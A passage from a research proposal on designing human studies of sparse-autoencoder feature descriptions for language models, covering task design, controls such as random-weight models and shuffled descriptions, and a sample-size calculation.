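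Another task would measure whether people can use a whole code. A reader would see the descriptions and strengths of the features active on a hidden token and choose which of four similar passages the token came from. Some readers would see every active feature, and others only the strongest five. *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (2021) used a similar method to compare image classifiers that rely on few or many features. People saw five features for both kinds, so the length of the list couldn't explain any difference. To test error detection, researchers would replace one feature in some of the codes with a wrong one and ask readers to find it. They should record time as well as accuracy, since the earlier experiments found most of the effect in time.

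All descriptions in this task should have the same format, because format may itself affect understanding. *Semantic Regexes* (2025) tested for this effect with 24 experts and 12 features, comparing ordinary sentences with a more structured notation.

Both tasks need controls at every count. SAEs trained on a language model with random weights would show how much readers can predict from regularities in the text alone. For whole codes, swapping the descriptions among features of similar frequency would show how much the correct descriptions help readers. Chiaburu and colleagues ran a comparable check by shuffling the captions of their image patches, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about zero.

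The number of features matters more than the number of readers, because features vary so much in clarity. The spread of scores in the intruder test suggests a standard deviation of about 0.25 between features. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5 percentage points between two counts, at the usual 5% significance level, the study would need

2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25² / 0.05² ≈ 390 features per count

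Detecting a difference of 10 points would take about 100 features. Four counts with 390 features each come to 1,560. With two readers per feature and 40 features per reader, the first task would need 78 readers, far fewer than the apartment experiments recruited. Differences between training runs would raise these numbers somewhat.

Researchers should decide beforehand what each outcome would mean. If people predict single features more accurately at lower counts, and the controls show no such trend, a low count makes features clearer. If accuracy on single features stays the same and only the full codes become easier to use, the benefit comes from the shorter list, so showing people the strongest five features of an SAE with a higher count might work just as well.
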